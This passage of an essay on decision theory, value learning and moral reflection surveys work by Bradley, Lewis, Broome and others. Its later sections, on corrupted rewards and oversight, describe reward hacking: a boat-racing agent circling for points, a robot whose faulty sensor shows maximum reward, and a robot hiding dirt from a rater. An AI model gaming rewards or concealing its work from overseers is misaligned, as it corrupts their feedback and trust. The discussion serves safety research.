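She may not have exact figures to revise. In *Revising incomplete attitudes*, Bradley (2009) represents a person without settled opinions by a set of probability and desirability functions, all compatible with what she thinks. A new judgement can then rule out some of these functions and still leave more than one. Suppose she is sure only that fairness is worth 7 and that the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of equal pay. Equal pay could have almost any desirability, as long as the desirability of pay by need offsets it. If she adds that pay by need is worth no more than 10, equal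 pay must be worth at least 6. This describes the person at the start of the section better than a single set of figures, because two rough judgements can together narrow down a case that neither could settle alone.

### Preferences from properties

Averaging treats fairness as a group of cases, and the cases must have values before the group can have one. Economists and philosophers have also tried to derive the value of a case from its properties. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) start from the "motivationally salient" properties, which are those an agent focuses on when she forms her preferences. A "weighing relation" ranks combinations of properties, and she prefers one option to another if the salient properties of the first rank higher.

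In Dietrich and List's example, an agent chooses between four cakes that differ in whether they are sweet and whether they are healthy. Her weighing relation ranks sweet and healthy first, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. If both properties are salient, she prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet one that isn't healthy. If only sweetness is salient, she prefers the sweet one, although her weighing relation hasn't changed. They suggest that serious illness can change which properties are salient. Someone who has had gallstones may start to choose food by whether it is healthy and stop caring whether it tastes rich.

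They assume that whenever two sets of salient properties are possible, so is the set of properties they share. Under this assumption, they prove that an agent's preferences fit this model if and only if two conditions hold. First, the agent is indifferent between options with the same salient properties. Second, when another property becomes salient, her ranking of any two options that both lack it stays the same.

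Under the condition about indifference, equal pay and pay by need would have to be equally good if fairness were the only salient property. The agent values them at 4 and 8, so some other property must also matter to her, such as whether the pay meets people's needs. She can therefore look for such a property when she can't say why one fair scheme is better than another.

A fixed bonus for fairness adds the same amount whatever else is true, so it requires the weighing relation to be what Dietrich and List call separable. This means that adding the same further properties to two combinations never changes which ranks higher. But someone may favour equal pay where everybody works the same hours and oppose it where they don't. Her weighing relation then ranks equal pay with equal hours above equal hours alone, but ranks equal pay alone below having neither property. The general model allows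 weighing relations like hers, which are not separable.

Dietrich and List argue that even modest assumptions make the model testable, although its two unexplained ingredients might seem to let it fit any behaviour. If at most three properties can be salient at once, there are at most eight combinations of them, so the agent can't sort her options into more than eight levels of preference. Researchers could also propose which situations make which properties salient. One suggestion, from Richard Titmuss's comparison of paid and voluntary blood donation, is that offering money can make people lose sight of the good a donation does.

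Such changes in preference don't have to involve new information. A Bayesian who changes her preferences because of what she learns must already have given it some probability, whereas a property the agent had never thought about can become salient. An agent may also foresee that her preferences will change. A man trying to give up alcohol may stay out of a bar because he expects wine to tempt him once he is inside, even though he would learn nothing new about wine there.

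In the model, general judgements are more basic than preferences between cases, which suits someone who is surer that fairness matters than that any particular pay scheme is right. However, the weighing relation gives only a ranking, so it can't determine whether fairness is worth 7 or whether it outweighs a loss of 5. Dietrich and List also leave open where the weighing relation comes from, and they leave the question of why a property becomes salient to psychology.

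### Values for whole futures

Some general judgements concern things that no finite experience could reveal. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski uses one such judgement to argue against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a computer program could work out an agent's utility to any accuracy from a complete physical description of the world. A program can read only a finite part of the description before it gives an answer, so two worlds that differ only in the parts it hasn't read must have almost the same utility.

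In Demski's example, pushing a button is worth 10, whichever day you do it, and never pushing it is worth −10. We can write each possible future as a string of digits, with a 0 for each day without a push and a 1 for the day of the push. A program can look for the 1 and report 10 when it finds it. If you never push the button, the program will search forever without ever reporting −10, because a 1 could still follow any finite number of zeros. No program can compute this utility for every future, so reductive utility excludes the preference, even though it seems easy to understand.

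In Jeffrey's theory, the agent needs only a desirability for "I will push the button some day", which is 10, a desirability for "I will never push it", which is −10, and a probability for each. It doesn't have to evaluate a whole future. Suppose it gives a probability of 1/2 to never pushing the button, 1/4 to pushing it on the first day, 1/8 to pushing it on the second, and so on. Its future is then worth 0. After one day without a push, the probability that it will ever push falls to 1/3 and its future is worth −3.33. After three days, the probability is 1/9 and its future is worth −7.78. These values are quick to calculate, and pushing the button now would be worth 10, so the agent pushes it.

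Dynamic programming can't learn the −10 from rewards. Each day without a push brings a reward of 0, and there is no last day on which the penalty could arrive. If γ is below 1, a penalty postponed forever adds nothing to the value. Without discounting, the Bellman equation doesn't determine the value of never pushing the button, just as it didn't for the loop between X and Y. The −10 has to come from a judgement about the proposition that the button is never pushed. An abstract judgement can therefore carry information about value that no reward at a single step could supply.

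In her review of Demski's essay, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy doubts that we need such preferences at all. She notes that nobody yet thoroughly understands agents with computable utility functions, and thinks it would be better to do so before generalising.

She also shows that the calculation isn't always possible. Suppose someone chooses a computer program at random, by flipping a coin for each digit of its code, and a machine pushes the button on day n if the program finishes after n steps. Anyone can check whether a push happens on a given day by running the program for that many steps. But the probability that the machine ever pushes the button is the probability that a random program eventually finishes. No program can compute this number, known as Chaitin's constant, to arbitrary accuracy. An agent with these beliefs therefore can't calculate how good its future is, even though it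 values only two propositions. The calculation was possible in Demski's example because he chose convenient probabilities.

Demski had not claimed a general solution. He prefers a version based on logical induction, a theory of reasoning with limited computing power, in which the agent may update its expectations in any way that doesn't make it too easy to exploit through bets. He acknowledges that if delay brings some benefit, such an agent could put off pushing the button forever while always believing that it would eventually push it. In a later comment, he said he had combined three separate points, about beliefs, utilities and computability, into a single contrast for illustration. An agent can assign values directly to propositions even if its utility for complete worlds is computable. The case of the person who values fairness relies only on this part of his argument, which Kosoy's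 example doesn't affect.

Kosoy's remaining objection is more relevant to fairness. She thinks Jeffrey's theory needs both a language for its propositions and a rule for updating their desirabilities. Bradley's rule partly meets the second need, as long as rigidity holds. The language is still missing, and none of these theories explains how an agent recognises that a new situation is fair. Kosoy also points to a rival theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, which keeps a utility function but still allows the agent's understanding of physics to change. It uses a different kind of expected value from the ordinary one, and she grants that it has its own drawbacks.

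### Values in the way an agent divides possibilities

So far, the agent has known which propositions to consider. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that the choice of propositions can be part of what a person values. She imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy. But when she plans lunch, she still asks "meat or dairy?" and not, say, "spicy or mild?", and this affects what she eats. Aronowitz thinks that Masha still values part of her old life through the way she divides up her options.

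In Jeffrey's theory, how an agent divides an option doesn't affect its desirability. Fairness is worth 5 whether she divides it by type of pay scheme or by size of firm, provided her figures are consistent. Aronowitz accepts that her argument doesn't apply to ideal agents, who can consider every division at once, whereas people have to choose a few.

Her example of Hamza, who cares about birds and is buying windows, shows what can go wrong. He divides the windows into single-pane and double-pane, although he knows that a visible coating matters much more because it stops birds flying into the glass. Suppose a window is worth 10 to him with a visible coating and 0 without one, and that 30 per cent of the double-pane windows and 20 per cent of the single-pane ones have the coating. By the averaging rule, double-pane windows are worth 3 and single-pane windows 2. He orders double-pane, and the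 shop will probably send him a window without the coating. Both averages are correct, and he chose the better one, but he could have had a window worth 10 if he had asked about coatings.

One could reply that such divisions only reflect a person's values, or a mistake about how to pursue them. This describes a machine with a fixed purpose well. If an engineer builds one robot to trim the hedges of a maze and another to find the way out, the first must track the height of the hedges, while the second only needs a floor plan. An observer could guess each robot's purpose from the distinctions it draws, but the engineer chose the purpose first, then the distinctions to suit it.

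Aronowitz argues that human divisions also have other sources, so we can't work them out from a person's current goals. In one study, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. The French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction, which matches a tendency in French to use a new verb at that point. People also store such divisions in memory, where they can be slow to change. Revising them all whenever goals changed would take a lot of effort, which would be wasted if the goals changed back.

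The evidence shows that people's divisions don't simply follow their present goals, but it is weaker support for the claim that the divisions contain values, because a habit of marking changes of direction probably doesn't express a concern for anything. Aronowitz says she knows of no experiment on whether a person's past values survive in this way, so Masha's case remains a plausible guess based on what psychologists know about memory.

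The two accounts differ on what Hamza should do. If the way he divides windows merely reflects his values, he should start dividing them by their coating. If it is part of what he values, then consistently overlooking what matters to birds would mean he was ambivalent about them, and he could become consistent either by changing his categories or by caring less about birds. This seems to give the categories too much weight. He may have copied the division into single and double panes from the shop's website, which would hardly be a reason to care less about birds.

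Aronowitz has a better case in Zaid, who doesn't care about birds at first but spends a lot of time with a brother who does. He gradually picks up his brother's way of dividing the world and begins to notice which windows and gardens are dangerous to birds. She thinks this gives him a reason to start caring about them, since it is better for his values to be coherent, though she isn't sure others will share this intuition. His new habit makes him more likely to notice what happens to birds, and he may come to care as a result. But the distinctions he has learned don't include the judgement that harm to birds is bad, since a farmer who wanted to get rid of birds would also need to know which windows and gardens were dangerous to them.

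## Can a judgement of value be learned the way a belief is?

A leaflet could teach Zaid which windows are dangerous to birds. It would be convenient if he could learn that harm to birds is bad in the same way. He would give that proposition a probability, raise or lower the probability as evidence came in, and want to protect birds to the extent that he believed the proposition.

The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1988 that this simple picture conflicts with the standard theory of how a rational agent changes her mind. He gave a shorter proof in *Desire as belief II* (1996). He was defending Hume, who held that no belief rationally requires a desire. Campbell (2017) recounts in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* that other philosophers thought the argument threatened the idea that there are facts about what is good.

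### Lewis's argument

Let A be any proposition, such as "the firm pays people by need", and let A° (read "A halo") be the proposition that A is good. Lewis's target, the desire-as-belief thesis, equates the desirability of the first with the probability of the second:

V(A) = P(A°)

This only makes sense if desirabilities run from 0 to 1. If an agent is 70 per cent sure that pay by need would be good, the desirability of pay by need is 0.7.

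Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) set out the shorter proof in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*. It has two further premises. The first, Invariance, is that learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is. The second is that a rational agent updates by Bayes' rule, so that after learning A, her probability for anything else is the one she previously gave it on the assumption that A was true. If the thesis holds both before and after she learns A, then

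P(A°) = V(A) = V_A(A) = P(A° | A)

where V_A is her desirability function after learning A. The first step is the thesis, the second is Invariance, and the third is the thesis again, applied to her updated beliefs. A and A° must therefore be independent. Learning that the firm pays by need must leave her exactly as sure as before that paying by need is good. Because the thesis is meant to hold for every rational agent at all times, this must remain true whatever else she learns.

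It doesn't. Suppose A and A° are independent and each has probability 0.5, so the four combinations in the table start out equally likely. A well-informed colleague then tells her that at least one of the two is true. Alternatively, a cynical colleague convinces her that the firm never adopts a good scheme, so A and A° can't both be true.

| | At first | After "at least one" | After "not both" |
|---|---|---|---|
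| Pays by need, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Pays by need, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Doesn't pay by need, but that would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Doesn't pay by need, and that would not be good | 1/4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Probability of A° | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Probability of A° given A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

After the first remark, the thesis gives pay by need a desirability of 2/3. If she then learns that the firm does pay by need, the thesis gives 1/2, but Invariance requires the desirability to stay at 2/3. After the cynic's remark, learning the same thing gives a desirability of 0 under the thesis, but Invariance requires 1/3.

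Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that saying desirability is only close to the probability of goodness, or proportional to it, doesn't help. Desirability can be much higher or much lower than that probability. The thesis is safe only in trivial cases, such as when an agent is already certain whether each thing is good and so has nothing to learn.

### Does learning that A is true change its value?

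Lewis argued for Invariance from Jeffrey's averaging rule. The weights in that rule are already conditional on A, so learning A can change A's desirability only by changing the value of some fully detailed case in which A is true. But such a case specifies everything relevant, including what is good in it, so the agent's own opinions about what is good don't affect its value. Lewis said he would have to value highly a case in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer terribly forever, although he gave it almost no probability.

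Bradley and Stefánsson reply that Invariance contradicts Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis was using, because that theory gives the same desirability to anything the agent is certain of. That is why the desirability of fairness fell from 5 to 0 in the earlier example once the agent was certain of it. In a draft of their paper, *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), they add that people will pay to make something true, but not if they think it is true already. The argument in *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995), by Arló Costa, Collins and Levi, also relies on Invariance, so this reply would undermine it too.

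They also object to Lewis's fully detailed cases. If every proposition has a halo, each case must include a claim about its own goodness. But someone can believe that rain tomorrow would be good without accepting that some propositions are about their own goodness.

Giving up Invariance blocks the proof, but keeping the thesis this way has a serious drawback. Suppose that on Lewis's scale from 0 to 1, anything certain has a desirability of 0.5. If an agent is certain that the firm pays by need, the thesis then requires her to be exactly 50 per cent sure that this is good. If she had been 90 per cent sure beforehand, her confidence would have to fall as soon as the firm adopted the scheme, even if nothing about the scheme had disappointed her. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that beliefs about goodness change in this way, and they attribute the change to the scale, since her ranking of possible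 worlds need not change. But "good" then means something like "better than I expected", which is not what most people mean when they say that fairness is good.

She could instead use a fixed scale, which keeps the value of each possible world the same and lets the value of what is certain change. Fairness would then stay at 5 when she became certain of it. Invariance is true on this scale, and Lewis's argument works again.

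### How good would A be if it were true?

The first colleague's remark ruled out only a case in which the firm doesn't pay by need. It is odd for this to make pay by need more attractive, because the remark says nothing about what the scheme would be like if the firm had it. In *Defending desire-as-belief* (1989), Huw Price proposed a thesis that avoids this result:

V(A) = P(A° | A)

Price keeps Invariance and Bayes' rule but rejects the original equation. The desirability of pay by need now stays at 1/2 after the first remark and falls to 0 after the cynic's. This seems right, since the cynic has convinced her that the firm would adopt the scheme only if it was not good. Learning A can't change the desirability, because the probability is already conditional on A.

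Lewis was trying to refute a weaker view than this. On the weaker view, what a rational agent desires depends on her beliefs, but two rational agents with the same starting beliefs and the same evidence can still value different things. As Campbell reconstructs his answer, Lewis thought Price's equation amounted to V(A) = P(G | A), where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. Two such agents would then have to want the same things.

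Campbell answers that G need not be the same for everybody. One agent's G might be that people are treated fairly, and another's that birds are safe. Each can learn from evidence which acts make her own G more likely, but she can't use the equation to discover that she has the wrong G.

Campbell also argues that Lewis's own thesis leads to an equation of this form. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. It is certain that H would be good and that not-H would not, so the thesis gives H a desirability of 1 and not-H a desirability of 0. By Jeffrey's averaging rule, anything certain then has a desirability of P(H). Once the agent has learned A, A is certain, so its desirability is P(H | A). By Invariance, its desirability must have been the same before. The thesis therefore implies that P(A°) = P(H | A). Campbell concludes that Lewis was wrong to treat A and A° as separate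 propositions that could have any probabilities, as in the table.

This seems only to move the problem. If A° is an ordinary proposition, the first colleague can still tell the agent that A or A° is true. The agent's probability for A° then rises, but P(H | A) stays the same because the remark rules out only cases in which A is false, so the new equation fails just as the old one did. Campbell acknowledges that Lewis could appeal to his earlier work on conditionals, which argued that no proposition can have a probability that always equals a given conditional probability. Campbell regards that work as controversial, but the example needs only Bayes' rule and the assumption that A° keeps the same meaning.

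### Letting "good" change its meaning

Hájek and Pettit reject the assumption that A° keeps the same meaning. In Lewis's thesis, each A has a single A° for all agents at all times. But if "A is good" means "I approve of A", as some philosophers have held, the sentence expresses a different proposition for each speaker, and can express a new one when her state of mind changes. After the first remark, the probability of the old proposition would still rise to 2/3, but "pay by need is good" could now express another proposition, whose probability matched her desire.

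Lewis had anticipated this reply and thought it too easy. If pay by need has a desirability of 1/2 for a person, we can always find some proposition with that probability, such as that a fair coin will land heads, but this doesn't turn her desire into a belief about goodness. Hájek and Pettit answer that some theories of ethics give a better reason for the meaning to shift. On one such theory, the right act for a person is the one with the highest expected goodness according to her own probabilities, so the meaning of "right" as applied to her changes when those probabilities change.

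The drawback is that people who seem to disagree may not be disagreeing. If one person says that fairness is good and another says it isn't, each may be correctly reporting her own attitude. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people who assume they are alike can still treat the difference as a sign that somebody has formed her attitudes badly. That gives them a reason to keep talking, though the suggestion presupposes that there are better and worse ways to form attitudes.

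A learner faces a further problem. If the meaning of "A is good" changes with her beliefs, yesterday's evidence for the sentence may not be evidence for what it means today. And if the sentence means that she approves of A, she is learning about herself. Hájek and Pettit grant that Hume could probably have accepted this, since he was concerned with beliefs about things that don't depend on our desires.

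### Separating facts from values

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep the meaning of "good" fixed and restrict what the agent can learn. They describe each possible world by two components, the facts that are not about value and the facts about what is good. The probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of its two components, so evidence about the first never changes beliefs about the second.

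If A is purely factual and A° purely evaluative, they are independent and remain so after any factual evidence. Suppose an agent gives each a probability of 0.5, then learns that the firm pays by need, that its profits have risen and that its staff are content. Her probability that pay by need is good will still be 0.5. The thesis, Invariance and Bayes' rule are consistent in this case. Neither colleague's remark is allowed as evidence, because each connects a fact about the firm with a claim about goodness.

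This shows that Lewis's contradiction can be avoided by preventing the agent from learning about value from facts. She couldn't become more confident that pay by need is good by seeing how families fared under it, and a pleasant feeling couldn't be evidence that she had done something valuable. Bradley and List argue that where facts and values are connected, Invariance is no longer plausible, so a supporter of the thesis can reject it.

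Their example is an athlete who is poor at the 100 metres and good at the high jump. She prefers worlds in which the standards for judging a decathlon favour jumpers. If she learned that she would run a very fast 100 metres, she might prefer worlds in which the standards favour sprinters. Her ranking of worlds therefore depends on what she expects to happen. This is reasonable for someone who wants to do well, but it is less clear that someone who wants to know which standards are right should change her mind for the same reason.

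### Expected goodness

The desire-as-belief thesis has a simpler fault, which doesn't depend on Invariance. In their draft, Bradley and Stefánsson imagine a sailor whose two friends, Ann and Bob, both fall overboard. The sailor is almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and almost certain of the same for Bob, and thinks saving both would be about twice as desirable as saving one. If the sailor gives a probability of 0.9 to saving Ann being good, the thesis gives saving her a desirability of 0.9. Saving both should then have a desirability of about 1.8, which the thesis can't allow because it equates desirability with a probability, and no probability can be higher than 1.

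Lowering the first figure would not rescue the thesis, because the thesis uses one number for both how sure the agent is that something is good and how good it is. With two friends in the water, the figure would have to be at most 0.5, and with six friends at most 1/6. With six, the agent would be no more confident that it was good to save a particular friend than that a die would land on six. Price's version also uses one number for both, since it too allows only two levels, good and not good.

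Broome (1991) had already separated the two in *Desire, belief and expectation*. He divides possible worlds into groups by how good they are. If Gᵢ is the proposition that the world is good to degree i, then

V(A) = Σ i × P(Gᵢ | A)

The desirability of A is how much goodness to expect if A is true. If each of two friends saved adds 10 to the goodness of the world, saving one is worth 10 and saving both is worth 20, even for someone who is certain that both outcomes are good.

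Evidence can change these values in the same way it changes beliefs. Suppose that if the firm pays by need, the world will be good to degree 10 with probability 0.6 and to degree 0 with probability 0.4, so the scheme is worth 6. The agent then reads that families have done well under similar schemes. She thinks she would have read this with probability 0.8 if the degree were 10 and 0.3 if it were 0. The probability of degree 10 rises to 0.6 × 0.8 ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.8, and the scheme is now worth 8.

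The colleague's remark that at least one of A and A° is true causes no trouble here, because it rules out only cases in which the firm doesn't pay by need. The probabilities given A therefore stay the same, and so does the desirability of A. But Broome has to give up the idea that a single proposition, "A is good to degree 10", always has the probability P(G₁₀ | A), because Lewis's work on conditionals counts against any such proposition. So the agent can't store her judgement about pay by need as one belief with one probability. She has to work out the scheme's value from beliefs about how good the world would be in different circumstances.

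Nissan-Rozen (2015) proves in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis* that Broome's thesis can hold together with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases, so anyone who accepts the thesis has to reject at least one of those conditions. The thesis also implies Invariance if the goodness of each world is fixed, and so conflicts with Jeffrey's rule that anything certain always has the same desirability. Bradley and Stefánsson resolve this conflict by letting the degrees of goodness shift, so that a fair world can be good to degree 5 before the agent knows that things are fair and to degree 0 afterwards. The fixed scale described earlier needs no such shift. The agent makes the same choices on either scale, because the two differ by the same amount for every option she still has.

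Other philosophers have tried to save the original thesis by switching to causal decision theory, which values an act by what it would bring about and ignores what it would merely be evidence for. Byrne and Hájek (1997) argue in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* that this is one way to escape Lewis's proof. Williams (2010) replies in *Counterfactual desire as belief* that versions of the proof still work in some forms of causal decision theory, and that the form that avoids them has other problems. The switch doesn't help with Ann and Bob, because saving both friends also brings about twice as much good. A causal version of expected goodness does handle the example.

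The evidential view of reward uses expected goodness. In de Font-Reaulx's hidden-parameter model, the agent averages over hypotheses using her current probabilities, whereas Broome would use her probabilities given that she takes the step. The two averages agree as long as taking the step is not evidence about which hypothesis is true. After the first colleague's remark, it is evidence, and the averages differ. If pay by need is worth 10 when it is good and 0 otherwise, its expected goodness is 6.67 on her current probabilities but 5 on her probabilities given that the firm pays by need. Lewis's theorem therefore doesn't prevent an agent from learning about value from rewards, remarks or anything else, although she has to be careful about which probabilities she uses.

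The concept of expected goodness doesn't specify what goodness is. Broome's formula follows from Jeffrey's averaging rule if the desirability of each complete world equals its goodness. Humeans and their opponents can both accept that, but they disagree about whether people's desires determine how good a world is. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood argues that rational choices maximise the expectation of an objective kind of goodness, and that a measure of the agent's preferences can't replace it.

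One of Wedgwood's examples shows how little the form of the equation settles. Suppose a person "prefers" whichever option has the higher expected payment in money. Her preferences will be coherent, because expected amounts of money always are. But she should then pay any price for a ticket that pays $2 if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected payment, so the total is infinite, although the ticket pays $8 or less seven times out of eight. Her sums would be correct, but she would have used money in the equation in place of goodness.

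## What can correct feedback when nothing is certain to be right?

The person who values lottery tickets by their expected payment makes no mistake in her arithmetic, so rechecking it won't help. She needs another source of information about what matters. But that source could be wrong too, and if the two conflict, she may not know which to believe.

### When any reward may be wrong

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues study agents whose observed rewards may differ from their true rewards. In one real case, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned a high score but lost every race. They also imagine a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. In their model, every situation has a true reward from 0 to 1,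 and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. They judge an agent by its regret, which is how much more true reward it could have earned if it had known the truth from the start.

If the rewards and the corruption could take any form, no agent can be sure of doing well. Suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 when it bakes a cake. Its sensor may be accurate, or it may reverse every reward, so that baking is really worth 1 and the shower 0. Both hypotheses predict the same observations. Over 100 steps, a robot that always stands in the shower has a regret of 0 under the first hypothesis and 100 under the second. If it splits its time evenly, its regret is 50 under both. It can't guarantee less than 50, because every step that earns 1 under one hypothesis earns 0 under the other. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that the worst-case regret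 of any strategy is at least half that of the worst strategy, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem.

The theorem relies on allowing every possible corruption function, including one that reverses everything. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that designers can guarantee that some "safe" situations show their true rewards, and that at most q of the remaining, "risky" situations are corrupt.

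This still isn't enough for an ordinary learner. Suppose there are ten risky situations, with rewards from 0.1 to 1, and at most two are corrupt. The agent can go wherever it likes and stay there. After visiting them all, it settles on a favourite. The favourite may really be worth 0.1, while the situation that shows 0.1 may be worth 1. Only those two would have to be corrupt. The agent would never find out, because it learns about a situation's reward only by being in it, so it would lose 0.9 at every step from then on.

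Everitt and colleagues show that this can happen even to an agent that treats observed reward as evidence of true reward, for almost any prior. The figure of 0.9 is for the worst case, and an agent that correctly believes corruption is rare will usually choose well. But the result limits what the evidential view can achieve, because an agent that knows a reward may be misleading can't correct it without further evidence.

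### Feedback from somewhere else

That evidence can come from what Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback, which gives an agent in one situation information about the reward of another. A supervisor can evaluate a situation that the agent describes to her. An expert who turns left instead of right reveals which way she thinks is better, and stories describe the value of many situations that the listener is not in. In the model, an error in the feedback depends on where the agent is when it receives the feedback, not on which situation the feedback is about.

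Suppose the robot can be in the kitchen, the garden or the shower, and in each place it receives reports about all three. At most one place corrupts the reports received there.

| Where the robot is | Report on kitchen | Report on garden | Report on shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Garden | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Shower | 6 | 3 | 10 |

An ordinary reinforcement learner would learn only the reward of the place it was in, so it would see 6, 3 and 10 and go back to the shower. With decoupled feedback, the robot finds that the kitchen's report on the shower contradicts the shower's own, but these two reports alone don't show which place is corrupt. The garden's report shows that it is the shower, because the 10 could be right only if both the kitchen and the garden were corrupt. If the robot moves between the three places at random and receives one randomly chosen report per step,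 it will take about 25 steps on average to collect all nine reports.

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true reward of a situation if it can observe that reward from at least one safe place, or from more than 2q places, where q is the maximum number of places that could be corrupt. If two places could be corrupt, the agent would need reports from five, so that the correct reports outnumber the corrupt ones. Once an agent can learn all the true rewards, its average regret per step falls towards zero.

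The majority here is reliable only because the assumption limits how many sources can be wrong. When a language model votes on its own answers, as in the self-training experiments, a thousand votes can all reflect the same mistake. Similarly, if the robot's supervisor wrongly believes that standing in the shower is useful, the reports from the kitchen, the garden and the shower will all be 10. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption suits faulty sensors better than people who misjudge things.

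One cause of such misjudgements is that people may have false beliefs about what an AI system has done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling those beliefs to interpret the feedback. For example, a woman may give a robot 9 out of 10 for cleaning a room because she can't see the dirt it has swept behind the sofa. If the robot takes her rating at face value, it will treat hiding the dirt as worth 9. If it models her beliefs, it can treat the 9 as her rating of a clean room, which is what she thought she was looking at. Her feedback is then informative even though she was wrong about the facts. But the robot's model of her beliefs has to be right. If it assumes that she could see behind the sofa, it will conclude that she doesn't mind dirt there.

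An agent can also protect itself without finding the error. A quantilizer is an agent that picks at random from its best-looking options instead of always taking the one that looks best. Suppose there are 1,000 situations and the five that show the highest rewards are all corrupt. An agent that always takes the best-looking situation is certain to choose a corrupt one, while an agent that picks at random from the top hundred has a 5 per cent chance of doing so. Everitt and colleagues find that this helps when good situations greatly outnumber corrupt ones. But the agent gives up some reward when its best-looking option really is the best.

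### Principles and cases that revise each other

Philosophers face the same difficulty when they try to justify moral principles, since they have no judgements that everyone accepts as certain. In 1955, Nelson Goodman discussed a similar problem in logic. According to the encyclopedia entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, he held that we justify an inference by showing that it follows the rules of logic, and justify the rules by showing that they fit the inferences we accept. He admitted that this looks "flagrantly circular".

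John Rawls later applied the idea to ethics and named it reflective equilibrium. Suppose someone believes that people should always keep their promises, but also thinks that a man driving to a promised lunch should stop to help at a road accident. She could decide that he should drive on, but she is more likely to change the principle, perhaps to "keep your promises unless breaking them does more good". The new principle would let her break a promise to a dying friend whenever a stranger would gain slightly more from it. If she finds that unacceptable, she has to revise again. Rawls also wanted people to consider rival principles, the arguments for them, and findings from psychology, economics and other fields, any of which may lead them to give up one of their initial judgements.

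According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, he wanted people to begin with their considered judgements rather than all their opinions. Considered judgements are those people make when they are well informed, are not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain from the answer. These conditions resemble the safe situations in the model of corrupted rewards, except that nobody can guarantee they remove every distortion. The entry cites a study in which the order and wording of cases affected professional philosophers' judgements, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect.

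A more basic worry is that a person's principles and judgements could all fit together and still be wrong. Someone who sincerely judges that people ought to kill at random, for example, could find principles to match. Critics of coherence as a test of truth call this worry the isolation objection, because a coherent set of beliefs may be cut off from anything that would make it right. Richard Brandt raised a related objection to reflective equilibrium, that no one had given a reason to think the judgements a person is most confident in are the most credible.

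Defenders usually reply that coherence is not the only requirement. The philosophers Baumberger and Brun argue that enough of the final commitments must have some credibility that does not depend on how well they fit together. On this view, the judgement that torturing people for fun is wrong has some credibility before anyone finds a principle that explains it, though a person could still give it up for a good reason. This answers the isolation objection only if such judgements really are credible. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that some defenders also compare a person who starts out committed to random killing with a scientist who starts out committed to creationism. Both may follow a good method and reach bad conclusions. The comparison is fair, but scientists can cite fossils as evidence against creationism, and it is less clear what evidence the killer has overlooked.

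Philosophers have begun to state the method more exactly. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun built a formal model in which an agent adjusts its commitments and a theory that systematises them to fit each other. Our own comparison with the Bellman equation is much simpler and uses two numbers.

Suppose someone rates the wrongness of breaking a promise at 8 out of 10 when she thinks about it in general, and at 2 when she thinks about a typical case. If the only requirement is that the two ratings agree, 8 and 8 will do, and so will 2 and 2 or any other matching pair. This is the loop between X and Y again, with no rewards and no discounting. Now suppose that each new rating gives a weight of 0.9 to the other rating and 0.1 to her own starting judgement:

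general = 0.9 × case + 0.1 × 8

case = 0.9 × general + 0.1 × 2

The only solution is about 5.16 for the general rating and 4.84 for the case. These equations have the same form as the Bellman equation for a loop with γ = 0.9 and rewards of 0.8 and 0.2. Her starting judgements take the place of the rewards, and even a small weight on them is enough to determine the answer. But if she had started with 1 and 1, she would have ended with 1 and 1, so a unique answer is no more certain to be right here than in dynamic programming.

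The comparison between dynamic programming and moral reflection fails when a person gives up a starting judgement altogether. Value estimates never change the rewards in dynamic programming, but Rawls called even our firmest convictions "provisional fixed points", which reflection can revise. He accepted that the same person might reach different equilibria depending on the course of her reflection. A new argument can also add a consideration she did not start with, while the equations in dynamic programming are fixed in advance.

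As a further safeguard, the philosopher Norman Daniels required the background theories used to argue for a principle to rest partly on judgements other than the ones that already support it. For example, someone might argue that nobody should be very badly off because people never really choose their misfortunes. If she believes this about choice only because she already accepts the principle, her argument adds nothing. Decoupled feedback needs separate sources for a similar reason, since the robot gains no new evidence if the garden merely repeats the kitchen's report.

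### Feedback at every level

In *Pointing at Normativity*, a series of essays begun in 2020, Abram Demski considers how an artificial learner could work without any ground truth. His main example is a child learning a language. Everyone the child hears makes mistakes, and nobody can state all the rules of grammar. People also recognise correct sentences more reliably than they produce them. The child still learns to tell correct usage from mistakes, and may eventually speak better than her teachers. What people say, the rules they can state and the corrections they make all carry information about correct usage, but none of them defines it. Demski calls the general task "learning normativity".

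*Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* relates the task to a familiar problem in AI. Designers train a system by giving it a formula to optimise, but no formula captures exactly what they want, and optimisation amplifies the difference. The paper calls for designers to be able to correct the formula, the way the system learns from it, and the way the system interprets their corrections.

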